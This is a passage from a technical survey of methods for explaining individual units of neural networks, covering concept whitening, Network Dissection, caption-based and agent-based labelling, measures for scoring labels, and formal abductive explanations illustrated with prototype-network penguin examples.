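One test used perplexity, which is higher for text to which the model assigns a lower probability. Removing 20 axes from a version of Llama 3 raised the perplexity of harmful answers from 3.9 to 12.9, but also that of harmless answers from 5.3 to 10.6. Removing five or more axes clearly damaged three Gemma models, raising their perplexity above 150. When another language model judged the answers, this method gave less harmful results than the original models in 23 of 32 comparisons. It beat ProFS, a similar method without whitening, in only 17 of 32, which is little evidence that whitening helps.

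Belo and colleagues started with unnamed directions instead of named concepts and labelled each direction by reading the ten answers most closely aligned with it. The labels therefore depend on top examples, as they do for units in an ordinary network. One harmful axis represented identity theft when its value was positive and bomb-making when it was negative. Belo and colleagues did not test the axes for leakage and left overlapping concepts to future work.

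### Leaving the trained network unchanged

In 2023, Proietti and colleagues described concept whitening as widely used for image networks, and two years later Joseph and colleagues knew of only a few applications outside computer vision. Several recent projects, including ConceptBasis and Belo and colleagues' method, use only part of concept whitening and leave the trained network's weights unchanged, as sparse autoencoders do. This is probably more practical for large models, which are expensive to retrain for each new set of concepts.

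In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) used whitening without assigning concepts to the axes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a trained network's activations. Standard probes favour small weights, and therefore directions in which the activations vary a lot. If the activations have a standard deviation of 5 along the background direction and 1 along the object direction, the probe needs only a fifth of the weight to get an equally large signal from the background. Whitening gives both directions the same variance, which removes this preference. Holstege and colleagues found that whitening made probes more reliable when a misleading correlation in the training data no longer held.

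A method that leaves the network unchanged can have trouble with named concepts too. Zhou and Gerych tested SpLiCE, which describes an image as a weighted sum of a few vectors named after words. On average, the vector with a concept's exact name had a weight of zero for 92.7% of the images that showed the concept. SpLiCE's AUC was 0.536, barely above guessing and far below ConceptBasis's. SpLiCE is designed to reconstruct the network's activations, so it can describe a tiger with "tiger" and leave "animal" at zero.

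## How do images compare with text and with models?

People usually name an ordinary unit by looking at the images that activate it most. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) point out in *Network Dissection* that someone still has to interpret a visualisation, and they wanted a program to do this instead. Later programs have produced captions, logical rules and formulas, and some can run their own experiments.

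### Matching a unit to labelled regions

Network Dissection needs photographs in which people have marked what appears and where. Bau and colleagues merged five existing collections into one called Broden. Its labels include 584 kinds of object, 468 kinds of scene, 234 object parts and eleven colours, along with materials and textures. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels.

The method first finds a threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the collection. It then enlarges each feature map to the size of the labels and marks every pixel above the threshold. If $M$ is the set of marked pixels and $L_c$ is the set of pixels that people labelled with concept $c$, the overlap score, called intersection over union, is

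$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L_c|}{|M \cup L_c|}.$$

Suppose the method marks 500 pixels, people labelled 700 pixels "airplane", and 300 pixels are in both sets. The two sets together contain 500 + 700 − 300 = 900 pixels, so the score for "airplane" is 300/900, or 0.33. If people labelled 4,000 pixels "sky" and 200 of these are marked, the score for "sky" is 200/4,300, or 0.047. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector for any concept that scores above 0.04. This unit qualifies for both concepts, and the method keeps "airplane" because it scores higher.

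The fixed threshold limits the score a unit can get for any common concept. If blue covers 15% of the pixels, a unit whose marked pixels are all blue can score at most 0.5/15, or 0.033. It wouldn't count as a blue detector, however reliably it picked out blue. This may partly explain why, as Freiesleben objects, only a small fraction of units even in ResNet score above 0.04 for any concept.

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed people 15 top images for each unit of AlexNet and asked whether a phrase described most of them. For the interpretable units in the last convolutional layer, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. People could evidently name many first-layer patterns that Broden had no suitable label for. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023), a survey of such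 methods, calls the need for a comprehensive set of labelled concepts a strong assumption.

Bau and colleagues also used the scores to test whether a network's own axes are special. They randomly rotated the activations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which loses no information, and found that the new axes matched 80% fewer different concepts. This is better evidence that the original axes are unusual than anyone could get by looking at panels of images, at least for AlexNet and Broden's concepts.

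### Captions and single words

The simplest way to describe a unit without a fixed vocabulary is to ask people. In *Network Analysis for Explanation*, Kuwajima and Tanaka (2017) had people look at what activated the units in one layer of CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet, and list visual attributes joined by "or". Kuwajima and Tanaka then gave these phrases as reasons for the network's answers. One reason for "ambulance" was that the picture had "rubber tires or heads of birds". The phrase may describe the unit well, but it is an odd reason for calling this photograph an ambulance. The units were chosen because they were active on the photograph and often active for the class, and their contribution to the answer was not measured.

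*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) automated the captioning with a program called MILAN. Workers first wrote 60,000 descriptions of 20,000 units in seven networks, each based on 15 top images with the active regions highlighted. MILAN learned from these descriptions how likely a person would be to write description $d$ for a panel $E$, and how likely they would be to write it for any unit at all. For a new unit, it looks for the description with the highest value of

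$$\log p(d \mid E) - 0.2 \log p(d).$$

The second term favours specific descriptions. Suppose people would write "animals" with probability 0.1 for a particular panel and 0.05 for units in general. For "grass near animals", the probabilities are 0.04 and 0.0001. The scores are −1.70 and −1.38 (using natural logarithms), so MILAN chooses "grass near animals", although "animals" is the more likely caption for this panel.

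MILAN's descriptions agreed with people's more closely than Network Dissection's did. On AlexNet, MILAN scored 0.38 and Network Dissection 0.24 on BERTScore, a measure of textual similarity. But the people had also seen only the 15 top images, so this agreement shows that MILAN describes those images somewhat as people do. Both could be wrong about the unit. For example, one unit in a scene classifier responds to grass near animals but not to grass alone. Its top images can suggest that it responds to grass near animals, but only photographs of grass without animals can establish that it doesn't respond to grass alone.

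*CLIP-Dissect* avoids collecting descriptions by using CLIP, a pair of networks that convert images and text into vectors. CLIP's training makes the vector for a photograph similar to the vector for its caption. For image $i$ and word $j$, CLIP-Dissect multiplies the two vectors to get a score for how well the word fits:

$$P_{ij} = I_i \cdot T_j.$$

The program also records the unit's activation for every image and chooses the word whose scores best match those activations. The candidate words can be the 20,000 most common in English, and the images don't have to be labelled. The program labelled the units in five layers of ResNet-50 in four minutes.

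Cosine similarity over all the images was a poor measure of the match, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit. The best measure focused on the images that activate the unit most and, like MILAN's, corrected for words that fit everything. The right label for an output unit is the name of its class. With Broden's concepts as candidates, CLIP-Dissect labelled 58% of a scene classifier's output units exactly right, compared with 44% for Network Dissection. For hidden units, CLIP-Dissect sometimes chose a higher-level concept than the evidence warranted. Because CLIP recognises airplanes, for example, CLIP-Dissect might well label a unit "airplane" when the unit responds only to white shapes on blue.

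All three automatic methods have, to some degree, the same gaps as top images. Oikarinen and Weng point out that MILAN uses only the top 15 images and CLIP-Dissect effectively uses about 100. Network Dissection uses every photograph, but only the 0.5% of positions where the unit responds most strongly. If a unit responds strongly to airplanes and less strongly to hospital beds, and the collection contains enough airplanes, none of the three labels will mention beds.

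Newer methods don't necessarily examine samples further down the activation ranking. A pipeline in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) writes a description from at most five top samples, then tests it on other samples. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) adds contrasting examples to the top samples, while *LINE* (2026) uses a language model to improve a label over several rounds.

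### Agents that run experiments

MAIA, which Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a language model that can write and run code to investigate a unit. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a successor, SAIA, which can retrieve a unit's top images, summarise what they have in common, generate new images from a written prompt and edit existing ones. An agent of this kind can make controlled comparisons that a panel of existing photographs can't. For a unit that seems to respond to pale objects on blue, it could generate a white cup on a blue table, change the table to red and compare the two activations.

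The MAIA-style agent in *AnyBottle* (2026) still gets its first ideas from top images. It starts with the activations of four top images and a written summary of what they show. It then has up to 25 rounds to experiment and revise its hypothesis, and its answer may list several concepts joined by "OR". This gives it a chance to discover a second concept that activates the unit, but if the four top images show airplanes, nothing in them suggests testing a hospital bed.

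Agents are also expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports that describing 100 units with MAIA cost about $65 for ResNet-50 and $116 for a vision transformer. On the first attempt, MAIA gave no description for about 10 of the ResNet-50 units and 20 of the transformer units. It is cheaper to run a fixed set of experiments and have a language model interpret all the results in a single pass, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) did for a baseline.

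### Rules, weighted sums and connections

A readable model of a unit is a model-based explanation. Some surveys instead use "model-based" for networks that are interpretable by design, which Zhang and colleagues call "active" methods. Such a network can still lack readable models of its units. For instance, the whitened "airplane" axis has a name but no formula in terms of concepts. *Diagrammatization* (Lim, Cahaly and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for pictures of a model's structure, such as a drawing of a decision tree.

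*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended Network Dissection from single concepts to logical rules. The search starts with the best single concepts, combines them with others using AND, OR and NOT, and keeps the ten rules with the highest overlap scores at each step. One unit in ResNet-18 matched the rule "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

Such a rule can score higher than a single word, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose 100 pixels are above the unit's threshold. People labelled 200 pixels "water", and 60 of these are among the 100, so the score is 60/240, or 0.25. Adding "OR river" brings in 50 more labelled pixels, 30 of them above the threshold, and raises the score to 90/260, or 0.35. Adding "AND NOT blue" removes 100 labelled pixels, only 10 of which are above the threshold, and raises the score to 80/170, or 0.47.

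With real units, rules of up to ten concepts raised the average score from 0.059 to 0.099. Network Dissection had labelled one unit "bullring" with a score of 0.05. The ten-concept rule scored 0.17 and included baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts but excluded football fields, so the unit seems to respond to sports fields more generally. Longer rules have an advantage, though, because the search adds a concept only if it raises the score on the images it is using, so some of the gain might disappear on new images. The search can also miss the best rule, since it keeps only ten rules at each step. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) presents a search guaranteed to find it.

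These rules treat a unit as either on or off, while Oikarinen and Weng's weighted sums of concepts predict how active it will be. The researchers estimated the probability of each concept with SigLIP, a network similar to CLIP, and adjusted the estimates to fit human labels. Their search adds one concept at a time and stops when another would hardly help, or when there are ten. For the ResNet-50 channel that responds to both skiing and dogs, one version of the formula begins

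$$2.78\,P(\text{snowmobile}) + 2.60\,P(\text{ski}) + 1.97\,P(\text{sled}) + \dots$$

A third approach is to read the weights that feed the unit. In the second layer of ResNet-18, each axis combines 64 maps from the first layer over a 3 by 3 neighbourhood, using 64 × 9 = 576 weights and a constant. Whitening and rotation don't add to the count, because once training ends they are fixed weighted sums too. These numbers determine the axis's activation exactly for every photograph, but few people could tell from them what the axis responds to.

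Interpreting the weights of a unit in a deeper layer also requires knowing what the earlier units do. CLIP-Dissect's labels suggest that units joined by a large weight usually represent similar concepts, so a unit's strongest connections can support or undermine its proposed label. But a connection with a large weight may contribute little if the earlier unit's activation is small. If the earlier units' labels are wrong, the explanation built from them will be wrong too.

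### How to score a label

Researchers can check a written label because it implies that some images will activate the unit and others won't. Oikarinen and colleagues found that nearly all methods for checking labels compare the unit's activation for each image with a list of which images contain the concept. Their example is a unit that responds to pets. Given six images, showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, the unit is active for the dogs and the cat.

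| Label | Share of active images that fit the label | Share of fitting images that are active | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Many studies have shown people a unit's top images and asked whether the label fits. This measures only the first column, where "animal" scores as well as "pet" despite being too broad. In the second column, "dog" and "cat" also get perfect scores, despite being too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues call the first column recall and the second precision. Gale and colleagues swapped the terms for the butterfly unit because they treated the unit as a predictor of the concept.

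Oikarinen and colleagues turned these two faults into tests. One removes a random half of the correct labels, to imitate a description that is too specific. The other doubles the number of labelled images by adding random ones, to imitate a description that is too general. A good measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five of the 18 measures passed reliably: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score (which combines the table's first two columns) and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve).

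AUC failed, mainly because most concepts are rare. Suppose a unit is equally active for 50 airliners in a collection of 50,000 photographs and inactive for everything else. A label that covers only 25 of the airliners has an IoU of 0.5, but its AUC (counting ties as half) is 0.9997, because each labelled photograph activates the unit more than almost all the unlabelled ones do. The AUCs that Chen and colleagues reported for whitened axes have the same weakness.

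Even a good measure can give misleading results if the test images are poorly chosen. To save effort, some researchers take half of them from the images that activate the unit most and half at random. Correlation passed both tests on ordinary samples, but with 25 top images and 25 random ones it often failed to penalise labels that were too general. If a unit responds only to white airplanes and the label is "airplane", a red airplane with a low activation would be evidence against the label, but 25 random photographs will rarely include one.

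Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the measures on units whose function they already knew, such as output units. They rated how consistently each measure scored correct labels above incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing is close to 0. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88. Checking only the active images scored 0.67, and correlation with the mixed sample scored 0.66. These results suggest that many published scores for labels, including those based on people's approval of top images, are weak evidence that the labels are correct.

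*CoSy* (2024) scores a label by generating images from it and checking whether they activate the unit more than control images do. Such tests favour labels that are too specific. If an airplane unit has the label "white airplanes at airports", every generated image may activate it strongly, and the test would not reveal that red airplanes in the air activate it too.

### Several descriptions for one unit

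If a unit has several meanings, a label that names only one of them is too specific. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) therefore gives each unit of a language model five descriptions. PRISM takes 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of the unit's activations and sorts them into five groups by meaning. A language model then describes what the 20 most activating excerpts in each group have in common. These excerpts cover more of the unit's activation range than 15 top images would, but they still exclude everything below the top 1%.

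To score a description, the researchers generated text that fitted it and calculated the AUC against ordinary text. For units in GPT-2 XL, PRISM's best description had an average AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.64 for an earlier method that gives one description per unit. PRISM's score is higher partly because it uses the best of five descriptions. When the researchers shuffled the descriptions among units, the best of five still scored 0.65. Without shuffling, the average over all five descriptions was also 0.65, about the same as the earlier method's score. That average fell to 0.52 with shuffling, so PRISM's descriptions do contain information about their units, but the result doesn't show that each one is more accurate than a single description would be.

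For Llama 3.1, the best of PRISM's five descriptions scored 0.71, while another method's single description scored 0.55. PRISM had no advantage on the features of two sparse autoencoders, scoring 0.57 against 0.57 on one and 0.54 against 0.58 on the other. All these scores are AUCs on generated text, a measure that tends to favour narrow descriptions.

Simulation is a more demanding test, in which a model uses an explanation to predict activations for new inputs. Oikarinen and Weng recommend using a different model from the one that wrote the explanation, because a model that misunderstands a concept when writing may misunderstand it in the same way when predicting. In one of the runs that Chiaburu and colleagues published, Gemma4-12b both wrote the explanations and predicted the activations. That could have inflated the scores, but it can't explain why they were so low.

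### One unit in three formats

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Vilone and Longo, 2020) reviewed about 350 articles and sorted explanations by format into rules, numbers, text, pictures and combinations of these. Zhang and colleagues rank formats by explanatory power, with logical rules first, then descriptions of hidden units, then maps of important input regions, and examples last. They argue that formats other than rules are incomplete until a person interprets them, which people usually do automatically. The ranking is based on how explicit an explanation is, but an explicit rule can still be inaccurate. For example, most of Mu and Andreas's rules overlapped only slightly with the unit's activity.

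The "airplane" axis in the 2nd layer of ResNet-18 is a good case for comparing the formats. The natural caption for its panel is "pale objects on blue". A readable model might be

$$\hat{a} = 3b + 2e,$$

where $b$ is the share of the photograph that is plain blue or bluish and $e$ is the share where blue meets white. The formula is invented, but it is the sort of thing the axis could be computing. The table compares predictions for four new photographs. For the sailboat, $b$ is 0.8 and $e$ is 0.3, and for the car they are 0.2 and 0.3.

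| New photograph | What the panel suggests | "Pale objects on blue" | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| White sailboat on blue water | Probably high | High | 3.0 |
| Cloudless blue sky | Depends on the viewer | Low | 3.0 |
| Blue car on snow | Depends on the viewer | Low | 1.2 |
| White egg on a red cloth | Depends on the viewer | Low | 0 |

Measuring the unit's activation on the empty sky would settle the disagreement between the caption and the formula. If the activation is close to 3, the caption is wrong that the unit needs an object. If it is close to 0, the formula gives plain blue too much weight. Neither result could contradict the panel, which only records that these ten photographs had the highest scores. The panel would be wrong only if the search had missed a higher-scoring photograph.

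Viewers can form a hypothesis from the panel and test it. The experiments with human participants did something similar by scoring people's predictions, but such a score depends on the viewer as well as the panel. Two people can look at the same ten photographs and predict different responses to the sky. They can also disagree about the caption, since someone has to decide whether a cloud is a pale object, though the caption leaves less room for this. With the formula, they only have to decide how to measure $b$ and $e$.

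Each format also leaves something out. The panel shows only part of the unit's range. The caption doesn't specify how blue the background must be or how much an edge matters compared with a plain area. The formula has only two variables, so if the axis also responded to vertical lines, that response would appear only as unexplained error. The full set of 576 weights completely specifies how the axis combines the first layer's maps, but it is almost unreadable.

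The most useful format depends on the user. Almost anyone can recognize airplanes in ten photographs, but a panel of skin lesions may mean little to someone without medical training. A caption is easy to share, and a researcher can search thousands of captions for the word "blue". A computer can apply the formula to a million photographs, though readers need some mathematics to understand it. In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Sokol and Flach (2021) argue that understanding depends on what people already know, and they distinguish knowing how to use something from knowing how it works. The caption may be enough for someone who only wants to predict which photographs activate the axis, while someone repairing the network is more likely to need the weights.

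### Patterns without a name

Image panels have an advantage when a unit responds to a texture or shape that the available words don't describe. Mu and Andreas found a unit with the rule "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three have vertical rails, which people can see at once in the pictures, but the Broden dataset had no label for them. Of the 88 units in their sample that detected something coherent, 28 likewise responded to a shared visual pattern but were described by words with no obvious connection.

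This is a stronger argument against fixed vocabularies than against text in general, since "vertical rails" is an ordinary English phrase. Similarly, Network Dissection labelled one AlexNet unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". But some patterns are hard to put into words at all, and the PRISM researchers acknowledge that their descriptions may miss them.

*Letting the neural code speak* provides some evidence of how much text loses. The researchers generated images from their written descriptions of monkey neurons and tested the images on computer models of those neurons. In visual area V4, the images pushed 96.1% of neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural photographs, compared with about 10% for random images. The short descriptions therefore captured enough to excite almost every neuron, but a test with generated images can't show that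 they included everything that would excite it. The researchers also compared images by the similarity of their descriptions and by the similarity of the neural responses they produced. Similarity between descriptions matched the neural responses less well than similarity between images did. Turning the descriptions back into images restored the match, perhaps because the image generator added typical shapes and textures that the descriptions left out.

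In the simpler visual area V1, descriptions of what suppressed a neuron worked less well than descriptions of what excited it. A panel of images could still define the pattern by example for such a neuron, or for a network unit that is similarly hard to describe. People could sort new photographs by whether they share the pattern, and researchers could then calculate the IoU for a concept that nobody had named.

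## Can a set of images be a formal explanation?

A panel of top images is exactly defined as a set of photographs that each activate the unit at least as strongly as any photograph in the probing dataset outside the set. Anything written this precisely is formal in a loose sense. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) use the word this way in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* when they replace the everyday idea of a concept with a function $c(x)$, the probability that image $x$ contains the concept.

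Researchers in formal explainable AI call an explanation formal only if it states a condition and someone has proved that every input meeting that condition gets the same output. A rule such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" is precise, but it isn't formal in this sense because it only overlaps with a unit's activity on some labelled photographs.

### Abductive and contrastive explanations

Suppose an input $v$ consists of several features with the values $v_1, v_2$ and so on, and a classifier $f$ gives it the answer $y$. *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* defines an abductive explanation (*Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution*, 2023) as a minimal set of features that guarantees the answer. A set $S$ guarantees it if

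$$\forall x:\; \bigwedge_{j \in S}(x_j = v_j) \rightarrow f(x) = y.$$

In words, every possible input $x$ that has the same values as $v$ on all the features in $S$ also gets the answer $y$. The symbol $\forall$ ("for all") covers inputs that nobody has ever seen. Minimal means that removing any feature from $S$ would break the guarantee. Without this requirement, the full set of features would always count as an explanation, because only $v$ itself matches $v$ on every feature.

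A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can change the answer when their values change:

$$\exists x:\; \bigwedge_{j \notin S}(x_j = v_j) \wedge f(x) \neq y.$$

Here $\exists$ means "there is at least one", so a single altered input is enough to show that a set can change the answer.

For example, suppose a classifier labels a photograph "airfield" exactly when it shows wings and at least one of a runway and a hangar, and one photograph shows all three. The label for that photograph has two abductive explanations, {wings, runway} and {wings, hangar}. It also has two contrastive explanations, {wings} and {runway, hangar}, because removing either set changes the label, while removing only the runway or only the hangar does not.

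The two kinds of explanation determine each other. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) presents the proof that each abductive explanation is a minimal set sharing at least one feature with every contrastive explanation, and vice versa. In the example, such a set must include wings and either runway or hangar, which gives exactly the two abductive explanations. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) illustrates the same relationship with a case where features 2 and 3 together guarantee the answer, and changing either one can overturn it. Programs use this relationship to search for both kinds at once.

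The features of a photograph are usually pixels, and proofs about pixels take a lot of computation. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) notes that VeriX, a leading program for finding abductive explanations, queries a verification tool once per feature. An image of 50 by 50 pixels therefore takes 2,500 queries, and each photograph that ResNet-18 classifies would take 50,176. *FAME* (2026) reduces the computation by reasoning with approximate bounds. It produced the first such approximate explanations for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, where exact methods are impractical.

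A proof about pixels might not help people much, even if it takes little compute. If an explanation fixes the exact colours of 3,000 pixels, a photograph of the same airplane taken a second later probably won't match them.

### Two penguins with the same explanation

Some networks already explain individual answers with images. ProtoPNet, a type of image classifier, compares parts of a new photograph with prototypes, which are patches of training photographs that represent their classes well. It shows the user the prototypes with the highest activations. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) uses an invented pair of penguins to show how such explanations can go wrong.

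The network has five prototypes and two classes, emperor penguin and royal penguin. Each class score is a weighted sum of the prototypes' activations. The names in the table are only for the reader, since the network learns patches without names.

| Prototype | Activation, first bird | Activation, second bird | Weight for "emperor" | Weight for "royal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
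| Emperor yellow neck patch | 3 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal yellow crests | 2 | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The first bird scores 10 + 30 + 7 = 47 for "emperor" and 5 + 80 + 30 = 115 for "royal", so the network classifies it as a royal penguin. If ProtoPNet shows only the top prototype, the explanation is that the photograph contains a royal beak with an activation of 8. The second bird has the same top prototype with the same activation, but it scores 60 + 70 + 7 = 137 for "emperor" and 115 for "royal", so the network classifies it as an emperor penguin. The explanation doesn't guarantee the classification, because it is the same for both birds.

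This explanation also implies that no other prototype has an activation above 8. To see whether that is enough, we can look for the worst case. Activations in this network can't be negative, so every prototype not shown is between 0 and 8. "Emperor" does best if the two emperor prototypes and the belly are at 8 and the crests are at 0. The scores are then 216 for "emperor" and 120 for "royal".

Adding the second-highest prototype, the neck patch with its activation of 3, lowers the limit on all the others to 3. In the new worst case, the emperor beak and the belly are at 3 and the crests are at 0:

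$$\text{emperor} = 30 + 30 + 21 = 81, \qquad \text{royal} = 15 + 80 + 0 = 95.$$

"Royal" wins even in this case, so these two prototypes guarantee the answer. A set of images can therefore be part of a formal explanation. The image that completes the proof shows an emperor penguin's neck, which is evidence against the answer, but it helps by limiting the activations of all the prototypes left out of the explanation. The proof also depends on the two activations, the weights and the rule that no other activation exceeds 3, so someone who saw only the two patches couldn't reconstruct it.

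### What a panel of top images guarantees

A unit's panel has a similar rule about what it leaves out. If $\mathcal{X}_k$ contains the top $k$ images from the probing dataset $\mathcal{D}$, then

$$\forall x \in \mathcal{D} \setminus \mathcal{X}_k:\; a(x) \le \min_{x' \in \mathcal{X}_k} a(x').$$

If the ninth photograph in a panel has an activation of 8, no photograph in the rest of the probing dataset has a higher one. The limit worked for the penguins because the network has five prototypes and the explanation accounted for all of them. No dataset contains all possible images, so a photograph outside it could have an activation of 20. Even searching every possible image wouldn't be enough, because the theorem of Geirhos and colleagues shows that the extreme activations don't determine the values between them.

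People usually want to draw a broader conclusion from the panel, such as "this unit detects airplanes". Let $\mathcal{I}$ be the set of all possible images, let $c(x)$ be 1 if $x$ shows an airplane and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\tau$ be the activation above which the unit counts as active. The claim is then

$$\forall x \in \mathcal{I}:\; a(x) \ge \tau \leftrightarrow c(x) = 1.$$

The double arrow means that every airplane activates the unit and that nothing else does. Nine photographs of airplanes confirm nine cases. If $\tau$ were 6, a single image of a hospital bed that produced an activation of 6.5 would refute the claim.

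The strict claim is false for the real units described earlier, so no amount of computing could prove it. VGG-16's airplane unit, for example, makes mistakes. Even for a better unit, a verification program would need an exact definition of $c$ that covers every possible arrangement of pixels, including blurred airplanes, toy airplanes and drawings, and nobody has such a definition. A second network could supply the labels, but the proof would then show only that the two networks agree.

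A cropped panel guarantees something about unseen images, though the guarantee isn't very useful. Suppose the unit is in the 2nd layer of ResNet-18, its score for an image is the maximum of its feature map, and a patch of 19 by 19 pixels produces the highest value, 12. Any image with exactly the same pixels in the same place will also produce 12 there, so its score will be at least 12 whatever the rest of it shows. The patch is therefore strictly sufficient for a score of at least 12, although it may not be minimal. But the guarantee covers only images that contain an exact copy of the patch. In the last layer, one activation depends on nearly the whole photograph, so the guarantee covers little more than the original photograph.

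### Guarantees limited to a dataset

Guarantees take less computation to check if they only have to hold for a collection of examples. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) defines a dataset-based abductive explanation by treating the inputs in the dataset as the only possible ones. Checking a condition then takes a number of steps proportional to the number of features times the number of examples. Checking it over all possible inputs is co-NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case.

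Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, show how easily such an explanation can fail. Their example is a classifier that outputs 1 if exactly one of two features is present and 0 otherwise. If the dataset contains only (0, 0), with output 0, and (0, 1), with output 1, then "the second feature is absent" explains the first output, because no example contradicts it. If (1, 0) is added to the dataset, the explanation fails, because the second feature is absent there too but the output is 1.

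A larger dataset can only eliminate conditions of this kind. Any condition that holds for all possible inputs will remain, but many that don't may remain too, and two remaining conditions can contradict each other. Suppose a dataset contains only two photographs. A white airplane in a blue sky activates the unit, and a brown cow on green grass doesn't. In this dataset, "it contains something white" is sufficient for activation, and "the background is green" is sufficient for no activation. A white airplane parked on green grass meets both conditions, so at least one can't hold for all inputs. Amgoud and colleagues prove that no method limited to a dataset can always provide an explanation, keep it minimal and rule out such contradictions.

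A panel of top images isn't even a dataset-based explanation until someone adds a condition, such as "the photograph shows an airplane". Anyone with labels for the dataset can then easily check the condition.

Statistics can extend the result beyond the dataset, but with a weaker guarantee. Yan and colleagues treat labelling a unit as machine learning in reverse. Training looks for a function that matches human labels, while labelling a unit looks for a human concept that matches an existing function. This lets them use standard results about how well a score on a sample predicts the score on new data. If researchers test $m$ candidate labels on $n$ randomly chosen images, and accuracy is the share of images on which the label and the unit agree, then with probability $1 - \delta$ every measured accuracy is within

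$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true one. With 1,000 labels, 50,000 images and $\delta = 0.05$, $r$ is about 0.01. If "airplane" agrees with the unit on 98% of the sample, we can be 95% confident that it agrees on about 97% or more of all images from the same source.

However, accuracy is a poor measure for rare concepts. If one photograph in 1,000 shows an airliner, a unit that is never active matches the label "airliner" 99.9% of the time. The guarantees for more informative measures are much looser. IoU depends only on images that activate the unit or show the concept, so with 500 of these the margin is about 0.10. For AUC, the margin for a concept this rare is about 0.33, so the guarantee is almost useless.

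The images must also be a random sample, and a panel of top images isn't one. The guarantee also applies only to the average over images from one source, so it allows exceptions. Yan and colleagues give the example of a neuron in a chest X-ray network that people take to represent cloudy areas in the lungs when it responds to a hospital's markings. If the cloudy areas and the markings always occur together in the source, a random sample of any size won't separate them.

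### What concept whitening would have to guarantee

Exact whitening guarantees that the axes are uncorrelated over the data as a whole. It doesn't tell us what follows when one image has an activation of 2 on the "airplane" axis. Let $a_1(x)$ be the activation of image $x$ on that axis. To read a high activation as "this image shows an airplane", we would need

$$\forall x \in \mathcal{I}:\; a_1(x) \ge \tau \rightarrow c(x) = 1.$$

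Whitening alone can't establish that a high activation on the first axis means an airplane. If we swap the "airplane" and "bed" axes, all the correlations are still zero and both variances are still 1. So if these facts implied that a high activation on the first axis means an airplane, they would equally imply that it means a bed.

The rotation step distinguishes airplanes from beds, but it uses only average scores. An average of 2 is compatible with some airplanes scoring −1 and some sailboats scoring 5. The high AUC that Chen and colleagues measured for "airplane" also doesn't prove anything about any single image.

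A whitened layer could still be part of a formal explanation of the network's answer. For example, a proof might show that certain activations on the "airplane" and "person" axes guarantee the answer "airfield". But the method used for the penguins would need limits on all the other axes, and whitening doesn't provide them. Whitened activations can be negative, and a variance of 1 limits how often extreme values occur in the data but doesn't rule them out in a new image. Soria and colleagues suggest that more meaningful latent spaces, such as those concept whitening aims for, might make formal explanations shorter, but they haven't tested this.

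### Proofs about units and prototypes

Formal explanations can refer to units without saying what those units detect. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) uses neural activation patterns, which list neurons that must be active and neurons that must be inactive. If a verification program proves that every input with a certain pattern gets the answer "7", the pattern is a certificate for that answer. A panel of images could illustrate each neuron in the list, but the proof would be equally valid if the panels were wrong or missing.

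*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) looks for the shortest sufficient patterns. It can only estimate them for large networks, because current verification programs can't check the results.

Soria and colleagues avoid these programs by using the structure of prototype networks. They define an abductive latent explanation as a condition on the point $\Phi(x)$ that represents an image in latent space. If $P_E$ is the condition that the explanation $E$ sets, the guarantee is

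$$\forall x \in \mathcal{I}:\; P_E(\Phi(x)) \rightarrow f(x) = y.$$

For the first penguin, $P_E$ requires an activation of 8 for the royal beak, 3 for the neck patch and at most 3 for everything else. The general method adds prototypes in descending order of activation until no other class can be predicted.

Two further methods use distances. A prototype's activation depends on how close it is to the nearest part of the image, and the distances between prototypes are known. If part of an image is 1 unit from the royal beak, and the royal beak is 5 units from the emperor beak, that part must be between 4 and 6 units from the emperor beak. Knowing the part's distance from two prototypes gives tighter limits. If two prototypes are 8 units apart and the part is 5 units from each, it must be 3 units from the point halfway between them. Once these limits rule out the other classes, the program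 tries to remove each piece of information in turn, which makes the explanation minimal relative to the limits it can calculate.

Soria and colleagues trained ProtoPNets on seven collections, starting with ten prototypes per class. The table shows the average number of top prototypes needed to guarantee an answer.

| Collection | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 8.8 | None in the sample |
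| Cars (Stanford Cars) | 12.3 | 140.6 |
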